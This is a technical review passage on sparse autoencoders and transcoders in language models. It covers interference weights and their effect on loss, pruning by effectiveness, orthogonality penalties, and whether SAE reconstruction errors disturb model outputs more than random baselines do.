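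The largest direct weight from "IN" to the logits raises the logit of "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. But it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths keep the logit of "utions" low. For example, adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 20. If the other paths leave the token with a probability of one in a million, this raises it to only about 20 in a million.

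Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case continuations. The weights, which reflect overlap with the readouts, vary much less than effectiveness does. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the maximum.

Turner and colleagues attribute the "utions" weight to superposition, because nothing in training would make that weight large if it could be adjusted on its own. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a wider model. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have shrunk some harmful weights.

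### When large weights help and when they cancel

Large weights can be helpful rather than interference. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights helpfully promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Ranking these weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes their order. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the most effective.

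A third feature responds to newlines in computer code. A token's position affects this feature both through direct weights and through the attention heads, but these two large contributions almost exactly cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30 per cent of what the feature needs to become active. The direct weights alone would suggest that the feature detects position, because the largest positive ones come from positions in the text.

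This feature's most important weights are mostly negative. The input from attention indicates that the surrounding text is code, about equally at newlines and at other whitespace. Negative direct weights from the other whitespace tokens raise how much attention input the feature needs, so it rarely activates on those tokens. A disturbance along one of these direct paths would have to be judged together with the attention input.

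### Helpful and harmful weights across the model

To find out whether these examples are typical, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking by the size of the virtual weight separated helpful from harmful weights less clearly and less consistently than ranking by effectiveness.

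This is expected from training on the loss, because the pressure to change a harmful weight grows with the weight's effect on the output and is almost zero when that effect is tiny.

A separate random sample of 7,765 weights gives a rough idea of how much harm reaches the output. Of these weights, 47.6 per cent had a positive average helpfulness, and about an eighth had no effect. When each weight was considered individually, the helpful ones reduced the loss by a total of $1.44 \times 10^{-4}$ nats, and the harmful ones increased it by $1.12 \times 10^{-5}$ nats, about 8 per cent as much.

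If the sample is representative, scaling the second figure up to all 331 million weights gives a total harm of roughly 0.5 nats per token. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, 4.94 nats lower than uniform guessing. The extrapolation is very rough, because a few weights dominate the totals and the effects of removing weights one at a time do not add up. Still, it suggests that interference weights together have a non-negligible effect on the output, although most have a negligible effect individually.

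### Removing many weights at once

Turner and colleagues also removed weights together, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. Removing 45 per cent of the weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70 per cent by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent by 0.07. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by about 1 per cent. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. But when only 1 per cent of the weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, the model was badly damaged even if the least effective weights had been removed first.

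The cut-off for removing 70 per cent of the weights was an effectiveness of $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ nats. The 232 million weights below it therefore have a combined effectiveness of at most 0.03 nats, which is less than 1 per cent of the 5.2 nats for all the weights.

The pruning results do not show that the summed interference on a given input is small. The removed weights include helpful and harmful ones, whose effects on the loss partly cancel, and Turner and colleagues do not report how much the output probabilities changed. Effectiveness also grows with the square of a disturbance, so the total depends on whether the weights change the output in the same direction. A thousand weights that each have an effectiveness of $10^{-8}$ nats have a combined effect of about $10^{-5}$ nats if their effects vary independently around zero, but about $10^{-2}$ nats if they all change the output in the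 same way on the same inputs.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) objects to scoring weights separately for a similar reason: weights can interact nonlinearly when several are removed together. It applies a learned ranking to the weights of the toy model from *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and evaluates it by keeping only the highest-ranked ones. The pruned model had a lower loss than the full model, which confirms that interference weights can be harmful in combination as well as individually.

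Total interference also depends on how often features are active together and how strongly. Costa and Tolooshams varied the number of features active at once in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. As this number rose, pairs of features were active together more often, but the average product of their strengths fell. Net interference within the reconstruction showed no consistent trend.

Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over a particular collection of text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticizes an earlier measure for the same dependence on the text chosen. That measure adjusts virtual weights according to how often the features they connect are active together. A weight that is irrelevant on ordinary text could matter on unusual text, where the paths that normally suppress its target may fail to suppress it.

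It is also uncertain how far the results extend to larger models. In a deeper network, later layers could amplify or remove an early disturbance, and normalisation would make the effect of each weight depend on the rest of the activation. The transcoder is also imperfect, and several of its features respond to unrelated things. Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's error back to keep the model's output exact but leave it out of every score, so their figures don't measure dictionary error. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. This is consistent with abundant interference weights, but that work did not measure their effect on the loss.

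### Making the features nearly orthogonal

If overlap caused most of the disturbance in a model, reducing it should make changes to one feature less likely to affect others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested this by training SAEs with a penalty on the overlap between decoder vectors:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

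A larger $\lambda$ pushes the directions closer to right angles. But if the decoder vectors have length one, 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions must still overlap: the squared overlaps of a typical feature with all the others add up to at least 27.

Miller and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far a model's output can differ from the ideal result when someone changes one feature. The bound grows with the average squared overlap. However, they assume that the model reads each feature along its own write direction and that the logits depend linearly on these readings. A transformer's later layers meet neither condition, so experiments are needed to determine whether less overlap helps in practice.

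They inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so that later layers received only its reconstruction. They then froze the decoder and fine-tuned the model on mathematical problems. Overlap fell with each increase in the penalty, while accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly.

In the main test, they found 12 features for male first names. While the model solved a word problem about a man with one of these names, they replaced that name's feature with another's. Thirty problems and every ordered pair of names gave 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model would use the new name and otherwise write the same solution. It used the new name in 62.2 per cent of cases without the penalty and in 74.9 per cent with the strongest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared, and accuracy was about the same at every penalty strength.

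Using the right name more often shows that the intended change took effect, but it doesn't show whether other features were disturbed. Two further measures check for this. One is the share of the original solution's tokens that appear in the same order in the new one, and the other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between the SAE features used in the two solutions.

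| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original wording kept | Divergence in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Reducing overlap did not reliably reduce disturbance. The two weaker penalties reduced overlap, but both measures got worse. Only the strongest penalty improved on the SAE without a penalty, and only slightly.

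Results for other concepts were also mixed. When Miller and colleagues swapped animals, the strongest penalty raised the share of wording kept from 0.761 to 0.819 and accuracy from 62.8 to 72.5 per cent. When they swapped locations, the features used changed less with the strongest penalty than without it, but the share of wording kept fell from 0.898 to 0.894, and the new location appeared slightly less often, down from 60.0 to 56.4 per cent. In Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties again made the new first name appear more often, and the two strongest were also better at removing the old one.

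Even the improvements are hard to attribute to reduced overlap alone, because the SAE used only about two thirds as many features with the strongest penalty as with no penalty, and the language model was fine-tuned separately for each penalty. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that changing a person's name should not affect the arithmetic, so stable accuracy is a weak test of whether the change stayed isolated.

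The penalty also treats all overlaps alike, even between features that are never active together, and it applies to the decoder vectors rather than the directions that later layers read. It could therefore remove much harmless overlap while leaving $r_i \cdot d_j$ large for the few pairs that affect the output.

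## Does dictionary error disturb the model more than other errors of the same size?

If the direction of an SAE's error made no difference to later layers, replacing an activation with its reconstruction would change the output about as much as adding a random vector of the same length as the error. Researchers have made this comparison since 2024, and the result depends heavily on how they choose the random vectors.

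### Gurnee's comparison with isotropic errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small on 2 million tokens of text. At one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced every activation $x$ with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. For comparison, Gurnee then replaced $x$ with a random point at the same distance:

$$x' = x + \|e\|\,u$$

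Here $u$ is a random direction of length one, with all directions equally likely. An error of this kind is called isotropic.

The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the isotropic errors, depending on the layer, and increased next-token loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens could not explain the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological because making them smaller might not make a reconstruction much more faithful.

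For small errors, we can express this ratio in terms of alignment. With $G = J^{\mathsf T}FJ$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\mathsf T}Ge$, and the average for isotropic errors of the same length is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|e\|^2\operatorname{tr}(G)/m$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{e^{\mathsf T}Ge}{\|e\|^2\operatorname{tr}(G)/m}$$

This is the alignment index for one error, but it uses all the directions that affect the prediction, weighted by their effects, instead of a single readout. Suppose that 100 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions affect a prediction equally and the rest have no effect. An isotropic error has 13 per cent of its power in those 100 dimensions on average, so a ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 would mean that the SAE's error has 29 to 59 per cent of its power there. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real errors may be too large for the approximation.

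Gurnee ruled out two simpler explanations. SAEs tend to underestimate feature strengths, which makes reconstructions too short, but correcting for length did not remove the gap. SAE errors on neighbouring tokens might also resemble each other and add up, while independent random errors do not. To test this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32 of each text and measured the effect on the following predictions, averaged over 16,000 texts. The KL divergence was lower for both kinds of error, but at tokens 32 and 33 it was still more than twice as high with the reconstruction as with the random error, except at token 33 in layer 11.

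For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and the change in length accounted for more of the difference. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect, because the residual stream contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, while an attention output comes from a single layer.

The average gap in KL divergence between reconstructions and random vectors hides wide variation across tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors of the same length. Many reconstructions had a KL divergence close to the random average, but many others had a much higher one. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, but Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens these were and no correlation with how common they were.

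### An explanation based on readout directions

One commenter on Gurnee's results, who had co-written a post on computation in superposition, suggested that the gap might be a good sign for SAEs. Suppose later layers read their input along many readout directions and treat readings below a threshold as zero, which protects them from interference. A small random error is almost perpendicular to every readout, so it shifts all the readings slightly, and the thresholds remove most of these shifts. An error built from a few feature directions shifts a few readings much more, enough to pass the thresholds.

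For example, suppose 10,000 readers have unit-length directions spread evenly over 768 dimensions, and each is unaffected by shifts smaller than 0.25. A random error of length 1 typically shifts each reading by 0.036, and almost certainly shifts none by as much as 0.25. But if four features have perpendicular write directions and each is read along its own, an error of 0.5 along each direction also has length 1 and shifts all four readings by 0.5.

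This explanation depends on the thresholds. When readers are spread evenly, the sum of their squared shifts is the same for any error of a given length. In the example, it is 10,000/768, or about 13, for both errors. If all readers mattered equally and responded in proportion to their readings, the two errors would do the same damage. Without thresholds, SAE errors could do more damage only by falling on directions the model amplifies more than others.

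The commenter proposed a test that compares two changes to an SAE's reconstruction. The first change is made by slightly altering the strengths of the SAE's features, keeping the number of active features the same, and decoding the result. This moves the reconstruction by some vector $\delta$. The second change moves the original reconstruction by a random vector of the same length as $\delta$. If the decoder vectors are close to the model's real feature directions, the first change should cause a higher KL divergence. The commenter had thought about the explanation for less than ten minutes and acknowledged that it fits best when an SAE has the right directions but the wrong strengths. It was less clear what to expect when the SAE has learned both imperfectly.

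Gurnee found the basic argument plausible but thought the full explanation was more complicated. Under the basic argument, random errors should all have similar effects, and the SAE's error should always be among the most damaging. But in the test with 500 random vectors, many reconstructions were close to the average.

This is a reasonable objection to the simplest version of the explanation, but SAE errors could vary in how strongly they concentrate on a few features, and an error may concentrate on features that are irrelevant to the next token. Random errors may also differ in their effects. If 100 dimensions matter equally, the KL divergence caused by isotropic errors varies by about 13 per cent around its average, compared with about 36 per cent if only 15 matter.

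Another commenter suggested that SAEs may miss some features, leaving them out of reconstructions entirely, while random noise has little effect on the model. Gurnee agreed that something like this was probably happening. It would also make the error lie along feature directions, but ones missing from the dictionary.

### Activation plateaus

If later layers suppress small disturbances, moving an activation a short distance should barely change a model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this on GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. Near the start of the network, they rotated the last token's activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence hardly rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by more than two thirds of its length. They call this flat region an activation plateau.

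They then applied the same rotation to artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The KL divergence started to rise immediately. The artificial activations vary most in the same directions as real ones, so those directions alone do not explain the plateau.

In their second experiment, moving a real activation towards another real activation changed the output within a shorter distance than moving it towards an artificial one. Heimersheim and Mendel interpreted this much as the commenter had interpreted Gurnee's result. They assumed that a real activation has around 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000, so the difference between two of them involves a couple of hundred. A random direction would spread its effect more thinly over many features, so the activation would have to move further before any reading passed its threshold.

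Plateaus are weaker evidence for this mechanism than they first appear. The commenter LawrenceC argued that linear features in a model that works correctly would produce similar results, even without superposition. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary, though perhaps not the kind that theories of superposition predict.

KL divergence also flattens the start of the curve, because it is quadratic in small changes even if the model suppresses nothing. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a similar step-like curve when they changed the activation just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct anything. They therefore preferred to measure how far the final layer's activation moves. By this measure, the curve rises linearly at first, then sharply.

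Other work supports the idea that the regions are related to content. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) distinguishes them from the regions where a network's MLPs act as a single linear function. The stable regions appear to be much larger, and unlike the linear regions, they correspond to differences in meaning. *Activation plateaus*, a follow-up from October 2025, describes a similar effect when an activation moves gradually from one text's value to another's. Later layers can change very little over most of the path but change suddenly somewhere in the middle.

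Because of plateaus, the ratio between the effects of the two errors in Gurnee's comparison can depend on the errors' length. If an SAE error is just long enough to leave the plateau and an isotropic error of the same length is not, the ratio could be large, even though both errors would have almost no effect at half the length.

### Baselines with the directional spread of real activations

Isotropic errors also differ from the normal variation in the model's activations, which is much larger in some directions than in others. Most of an isotropic error falls in directions where the activations hardly vary. Gurnee had suggested this as a possible explanation for the result, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) developed baselines to test it in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

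Lee and Heimersheim first found a flaw in Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison. Moving from $x$ towards another activation means adding a multiple of $x_{\text{other}} - x$, which also removes part of the original activation. This removal may be particularly disruptive, since earlier work by Jack Lindsey had found that removing an SAE feature affected the model much more than doubling the feature's strength. They therefore used the difference between two activations unrelated to the text being changed.

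| Baseline | Direction of the perturbation | Removes part of the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any direction, all equally likely | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | Artificial activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real difference | Another real activation minus the original | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Difference of two artificial activations | No |
| Real mixture | Difference of two other real activations | No |

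Lee and Heimersheim applied each perturbation to the layer 6 activations of GPT-2 Small on about 2 million tokens, varying the perturbation's length from 0 to 101. The average distance between two real activations at this layer is about 82.

Perturbations that removed part of the original activation changed the output more than mixtures of the same length. Covariance-matched mixtures changed it more than isotropic perturbations. But covariance-matched and real mixtures had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the higher sensitivity to real activations in the earlier study came largely from removing part of the original activation. Heimersheim later added a note to that study saying he was less confident in the result.

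The two mixtures' nearly equal effects also count against the readout explanation. Both have the same directional spread, but only the real mixture is a difference between actual sets of active features. If concentrating a disturbance on relatively few features made it much more damaging, the real mixture should have had a clearly larger effect. This evidence is not conclusive, because a disturbance spread over a couple of hundred features may still be too thin to push individual readings past their thresholds.

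Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed that reconstructions changed the output much more than isotropic errors of the same length. Most of this excess disappeared when they used either mixture as the baseline. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features all had nearly the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched mixture.

Lee and Heimersheim conclude in their abstract that SAE errors are no longer pathologically high compared with the improved baseline. They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they report considerable variation between layers and do not explain it. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that a few very large activation components could dominate a covariance-matched baseline. This effect may be stronger at some layers than at others. Lee and Heimersheim also compared averages over tokens, so their result does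 not explain why some of Gurnee's reconstructions were much worse than others. They acknowledge that the average may be too simple a summary and that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

A mixture may not be the right baseline for every part of an SAE's error. When an SAE underestimates feature strengths, its error subtracts from the original activation $x$, which mixtures are designed to avoid. A baseline that also matched the error's average overlap with $x$ would show how much this difference matters.

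### Tests with SAE feature directions

Lee and Heimersheim also added single SAE features that were not active in the text. All the features they tested had a larger effect than isotropic directions, but the effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than that of the covariance-matched mixture. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had larger effects. Features from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's output, either alone or together with its activations, did not have larger effects than those from ordinary SAEs.

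According to the readout explanation, a disturbance along a single feature direction should be the most concentrated possible and should leave the plateau sooner than a mixture. The inconsistent results could mean that the thresholds matter little or that SAE decoder vectors only roughly match the model's own features.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested combinations of features. They moved real activations near the start of GPT-2 Small towards five kinds of target and recorded how far along each path the final layer's activation changed fastest. An earlier change means the model is more sensitive to that direction. They built "matched features" by replacing each active SAE feature of the original activation with another that is active about as often. For "structured features", they chose the strongest feature in a similar way, then chose the others so that their overlaps with it matched those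 in the original activation.

| Target | Length at which change is fastest | Percentage of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 51.6 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| Structured features | 21.7 | 55.7 |
| Matched features | 24.8 | 57.1 |
| Artificial activation | 26.2 | 64.9 |

The structured features came closest to behaving like a real activation, so the relationships between features seem to matter. Part of their advantage arose because their targets were further from the starting point. When distance was measured as a percentage of the way to the target, the difference between the two methods was small.

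A second test started from each kind of point and moved towards an artificial activation. The plateaus around real activations were clearer than those around either kind of synthetic combination. The plateaus around structured features looked similar to those around artificial activations, and those around matched features were even less clear. Combining plausible SAE features at plausible strengths is evidently not enough to make a point as robust as a real activation.

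By contrast, moving towards a reconstruction had almost the same effect as moving towards the real activation, and reconstructions had plateaus too. So the SAE's error does not turn an activation into something the model treats as random. But this test is less direct than Gurnee's, because the error is in the target and the fastest change occurs when the activation has moved only about halfway to it. All these movements also remove part of the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's criticism applies.

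### Results on larger models in 2026

More recent studies have tested feature directions on larger models but have not repeated Gurnee's comparison of whole reconstruction errors. *Finding features in transformers* (March 2026) compares SAE features with differences between random pairs of real activations and with contrastive directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. A contrastive direction is the difference between the average activations for two sets of matched texts, such as English sentences and their Mandarin translations.

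Contrastive directions changed the later layers at much smaller rotations than SAE features or random differences did. In most cases, SAE features behaved much like the random differences, whether the features were strongly active on the text, chosen at random or associated with the other language. The study treats this as evidence that SAEs do not find the features the model uses in its computation.

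A later study with a different measure reached a more favourable conclusion. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) asks whether the model is more sensitive to a single feature direction than to a mixture of two. It takes two perpendicular directions and finds how far an activation must move along each to leave the plateau. If these distances are $A$ and $B$, the boundary for mixtures is modelled as

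$$\left(\frac{a}{A}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^p = 1$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of each direction in the mixture. If $p = 2$, the model responds to the total size of the scaled perturbation, however it is divided. If $p$ is greater than 2, it is less sensitive to mixtures than to the directions alone. If $p$ is infinite, each direction has its own independent threshold.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports an average exponent of 2.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47) for 33 of the most active SAE features at an early layer of Gemma 2-9B. The average was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.05 for random differences between real activations. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

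These exponents imply small effects. To leave the plateau, an equal mixture of two SAE features has to be about 4 per cent longer, after scaling, than either feature alone. The figure is about 6 per cent for contrastive directions and 1 per cent for random differences. It would be 41 per cent if each direction had its own threshold. However, imprecise estimates of the real feature directions would lower the exponent. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was well above 2 and fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the real ones.

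The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. The first compares how far one has to move along each direction. The second divides by that distance and measures only how directions combine. SAE features can therefore be more influential than mixtures of SAE features without being more influential than random differences.

The second result supports one assumption of the readout explanation, since evenly spread readers without thresholds would give an exponent of 2. But the study also mentions other possible explanations. Plateaus could reflect a more general robustness, or the model could be returning activations to a curved surface where they normally lie. Preliminary searches for directions with high exponents also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

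### Equal KL divergence and different directions

Lee and Heimersheim explain why a difference between two real activations is a useful baseline. If activations are sums of feature directions, the constant offset cancels and

$$x_1 - x_2 = \sum_i \left[a_i(x_1) - a_i(x_2)\right] d_i$$

The baseline is therefore a mixture of feature changes that strengthens some features and weakens others. Some of these changes can be unrealistic, because subtracting a feature that is absent from the text would give it a negative strength. The covariance-matched mixture varies in the same directions, though it is not an exact combination of feature changes.

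An SAE error that disturbs the model as much as this baseline is not unusually harmful for its length. But we would also expect this result if the error, like differential correlations, looked like a real change in the input. Matching the baseline therefore does not show whether later layers respond to the error as they would to a change in features.

Errors with equal KL divergence can also point in different directions. For example, an error that changes the tense of a predicted verb can have the same KL divergence as one that changes its language, even though the two shift different readouts. Let $C$ be the average squared-error matrix of the baseline, scaled to have the same trace as the SAE's matrix $M$. In the small-error approximation, if the sensitivity matrix $G$ were the same for every text, equal average KL divergence would mean only that $\operatorname{tr}(GM) = \operatorname{tr}(GC)$.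 This is one constraint on a symmetric matrix that, in 768 dimensions, has 295,296 independent entries.

The size of the KL divergence also does not show whether a disturbance is harmful. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary that removes parts of the activation irrelevant to the prediction. Its reconstructions had a KL divergence of 495, compared with 109 for a standard SAE that keeps a fixed number of features, but they gave the correct next token more probability than the original activations did.

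To find out whether an SAE's error $e$ acts like a change in features, we would have to project it onto the directions that later layers read. For each text, let the rows of $R$ be the gradients of several later neurons' inputs with respect to the activation. We could then compare the shifts $Re$ with $R d_i$, the shifts caused by a change in feature $i$. The error acts like a change in a few features if those changes explain most of $Re$ but much less of the shifts from covariance-matched mixtures of the same length. If feature changes explain both equally well, the error has no more feature structure than its directional spread would produce.

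The comparison with mixtures is necessary because a large dictionary can partly fit almost any vector. It would also be better to estimate the $d_i$ independently of the SAE, for example from contrastive texts, since a feature missing from the dictionary could otherwise go unnoticed.

A second baseline would test whether the error depends on the particular text. It would add the SAE's errors from other texts to the activations, rescaling each to the length of the error it replaces. If error length is unrelated to direction, the exchanged errors have the same matrix $M$ as the originals, and so the same alignment index for every fixed readout. If the original errors still shifted the text's own gradient directions more, the SAE would be losing information that matters for that text in particular.

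## What the error contains and which later features it reaches

An SAE's error can fall on a readout direction because it resembles a feature or because it contains a feature that the dictionary left out. Later layers receive a wrong reading in both cases. A larger dictionary may capture the omitted feature, but it may not reduce noise that happens to lie along a feature's write direction.

### Four sources of error

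Suppose that an activation is a sum of features plus a part $\rho$ that has no sparse description, and that a dictionary has learned the exact write directions of the features in a set $L$. Leaving out constant offsets, the error is

$$e = \sum_{i \notin L} a_i d_i \;+\! \sum_{i \in L,\; a_i > 0}\! (a_i - \hat{a}_i)\, d_i \;-\! \sum_{i \in L,\; a_i = 0}\! \hat{a}_i d_i \;+\; \rho$$

From left to right, the terms are features the dictionary never learned, learned features with the wrong strength, features the encoder activated although they were absent, and a remainder.

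For example, suppose a text is in French (strength 1), contains a recipe (strength 0.5) and doesn't mention a dog. The SAE gives "French" a strength of 0.8, has no feature for recipes and activates "dog" at 0.3. The error is then $0.2\,d_{\text{French}} + 0.5\,d_{\text{recipe}} - 0.3\,d_{\text{dog}}$. If the three directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each feature is read along its own direction, then replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction lowers the readings for French and recipes by 0.2 and 0.5 and raises the reading for dogs by 0.3.

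When an SAE misses a feature, gets its strength wrong or activates it falsely, the error lies along that feature's write direction by construction. If later layers read close to those directions, almost any imperfect SAE will have a high alignment index for some readouts, and the index will not identify the cause. Suppose that in a model with 768 dimensions, the whole error lies along 50 perpendicular write directions, with equal power in each. The index for a readout along any of them is 768/50, or about 15, whether the dictionary lacks the 50 features, gets their strengths wrong at random or activates them when they are absent.

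Comparing several readers doesn't resolve this either, because omitting a feature affects each reader as removing it from the text would. An omission therefore passes the strictest test for mimicry.

Real decoder vectors only approximate the write directions. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the decoder vector for feature $i$, the mismatch adds $\hat{a}_i(d_i - \hat{d}_i)$ to the error for each active feature. This term need not lie along any write direction.

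### Predicting the error from the activation

If a dictionary lacks some features, a linear map should be able to recover part of the error from the activation. Suppose the dictionary has learned only the first of two perpendicular features. The error is then $a_2 d_2$, which is the projection of the activation onto $d_2$. Irregular mistakes in a learned feature's strength have no such linear relation to the activation.

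Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted maps of this kind for published SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each map on about 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The best linear map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE. The error was less predictable for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features.

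An SAE that underestimates every feature's strength by the same fraction would also leave a linearly predictable error. The reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. But if this shrinkage explained the result, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation would be near 1, and it was actually around 0.5.

The linear map predicts part of the error, which Engels and colleagues call linear error. They call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. The features that a larger dictionary adds therefore seem to have been part of the smaller dictionary's linear error. The trend suggests that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became, though this assumes that the trend continues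 well beyond the sizes tested.

Engels and colleagues suggest that linear error consists mostly of features not yet learned and of a dense component like $\rho$. They attribute most of the nonlinear error to mistakes the SAE introduces when it represents the features it has learned. (Their formula gives these mistakes the opposite sign to the one that $e = x - \hat{x}$ requires, which does not affect the variance figures.)

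To test this interpretation, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations whose features they knew. They deleted features from the dictionary, added noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate mistakes the SAE introduces. Their estimates of the two components correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise, so the interpretation depends on the model's features being arranged like those of an SAE. If missing features overlap with learned ones, a linear map cannot separate them fully, and some of the omitted signal ends up in the nonlinear part.

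### How the two parts differ

One comparison uses the squared length of each part. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features with unit directions $d_i$, each either absent or active at a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features, which equals the vector's dot product with $\sum_i s_i d_i$, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly. If the strengths vary and the features overlap slightly, the prediction is only approximate but should still be good.

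Engels and colleagues could use the activation to predict between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the squared length of complete SAE errors. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error, as we would expect if the nonlinear error contained fewer intact features.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for nonlinear error. Features learned from linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part probably contains some features, and the linear part probably contains other things too.

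They added one part of the error at a time back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the increase in next-token loss disappeared. In SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, perhaps slightly more for linear error. Neither part seems much more concentrated than the other in the directions that affect predictions. The shares need not add up to 100 per cent, because the effect of restoring one part can depend on whether the other is present.

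If the nonlinear error came mainly from an encoder that misjudges strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder vectors fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best features and strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. This is only limited evidence against encoder mistakes as the main source, because the search was greedy and could not correct inexact decoder vectors.

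### Known features that dictionaries miss

Synthetic data with known features offers a more direct test of what an SAE omits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 dictionary features and a target of 20 active features, to match the data.

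In the more realistic version, some features were active on about 6 per cent of inputs and others on only a few in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features on every input, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most frequent.

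SAEs with the same explained variance can therefore make very different errors. In this data, a feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active, so the most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 60 per cent of the variance. The remaining features account for about 40 per cent, but the SAE left only 29 per cent unexplained, so it must have reconstructed some of their contribution from directions that do not match any of them.

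By the same calculation, the most frequent 43 per cent of features supply almost 99 per cent of the variance. If these are the features the TopK SAE recovered, nearly all of its error must come from wrong strengths, wrongly chosen features or inexact directions, rather than from omitted features.

Frequency is not the only problem. In a version where every feature was equally common, three of the four SAEs recovered almost none of the features, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder vector. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

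This is a hard test, perhaps harder than one on a language model. Reading 3,200 features reliably with a fixed threshold when 20 are active would take about 1,300 dimensions, according to the condition $m > 8K\ln N$ for random directions, and the test has only 100. The recovery rates show that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that decoder vectors match write directions, but because the test is so hard, they are not estimates for real SAEs.

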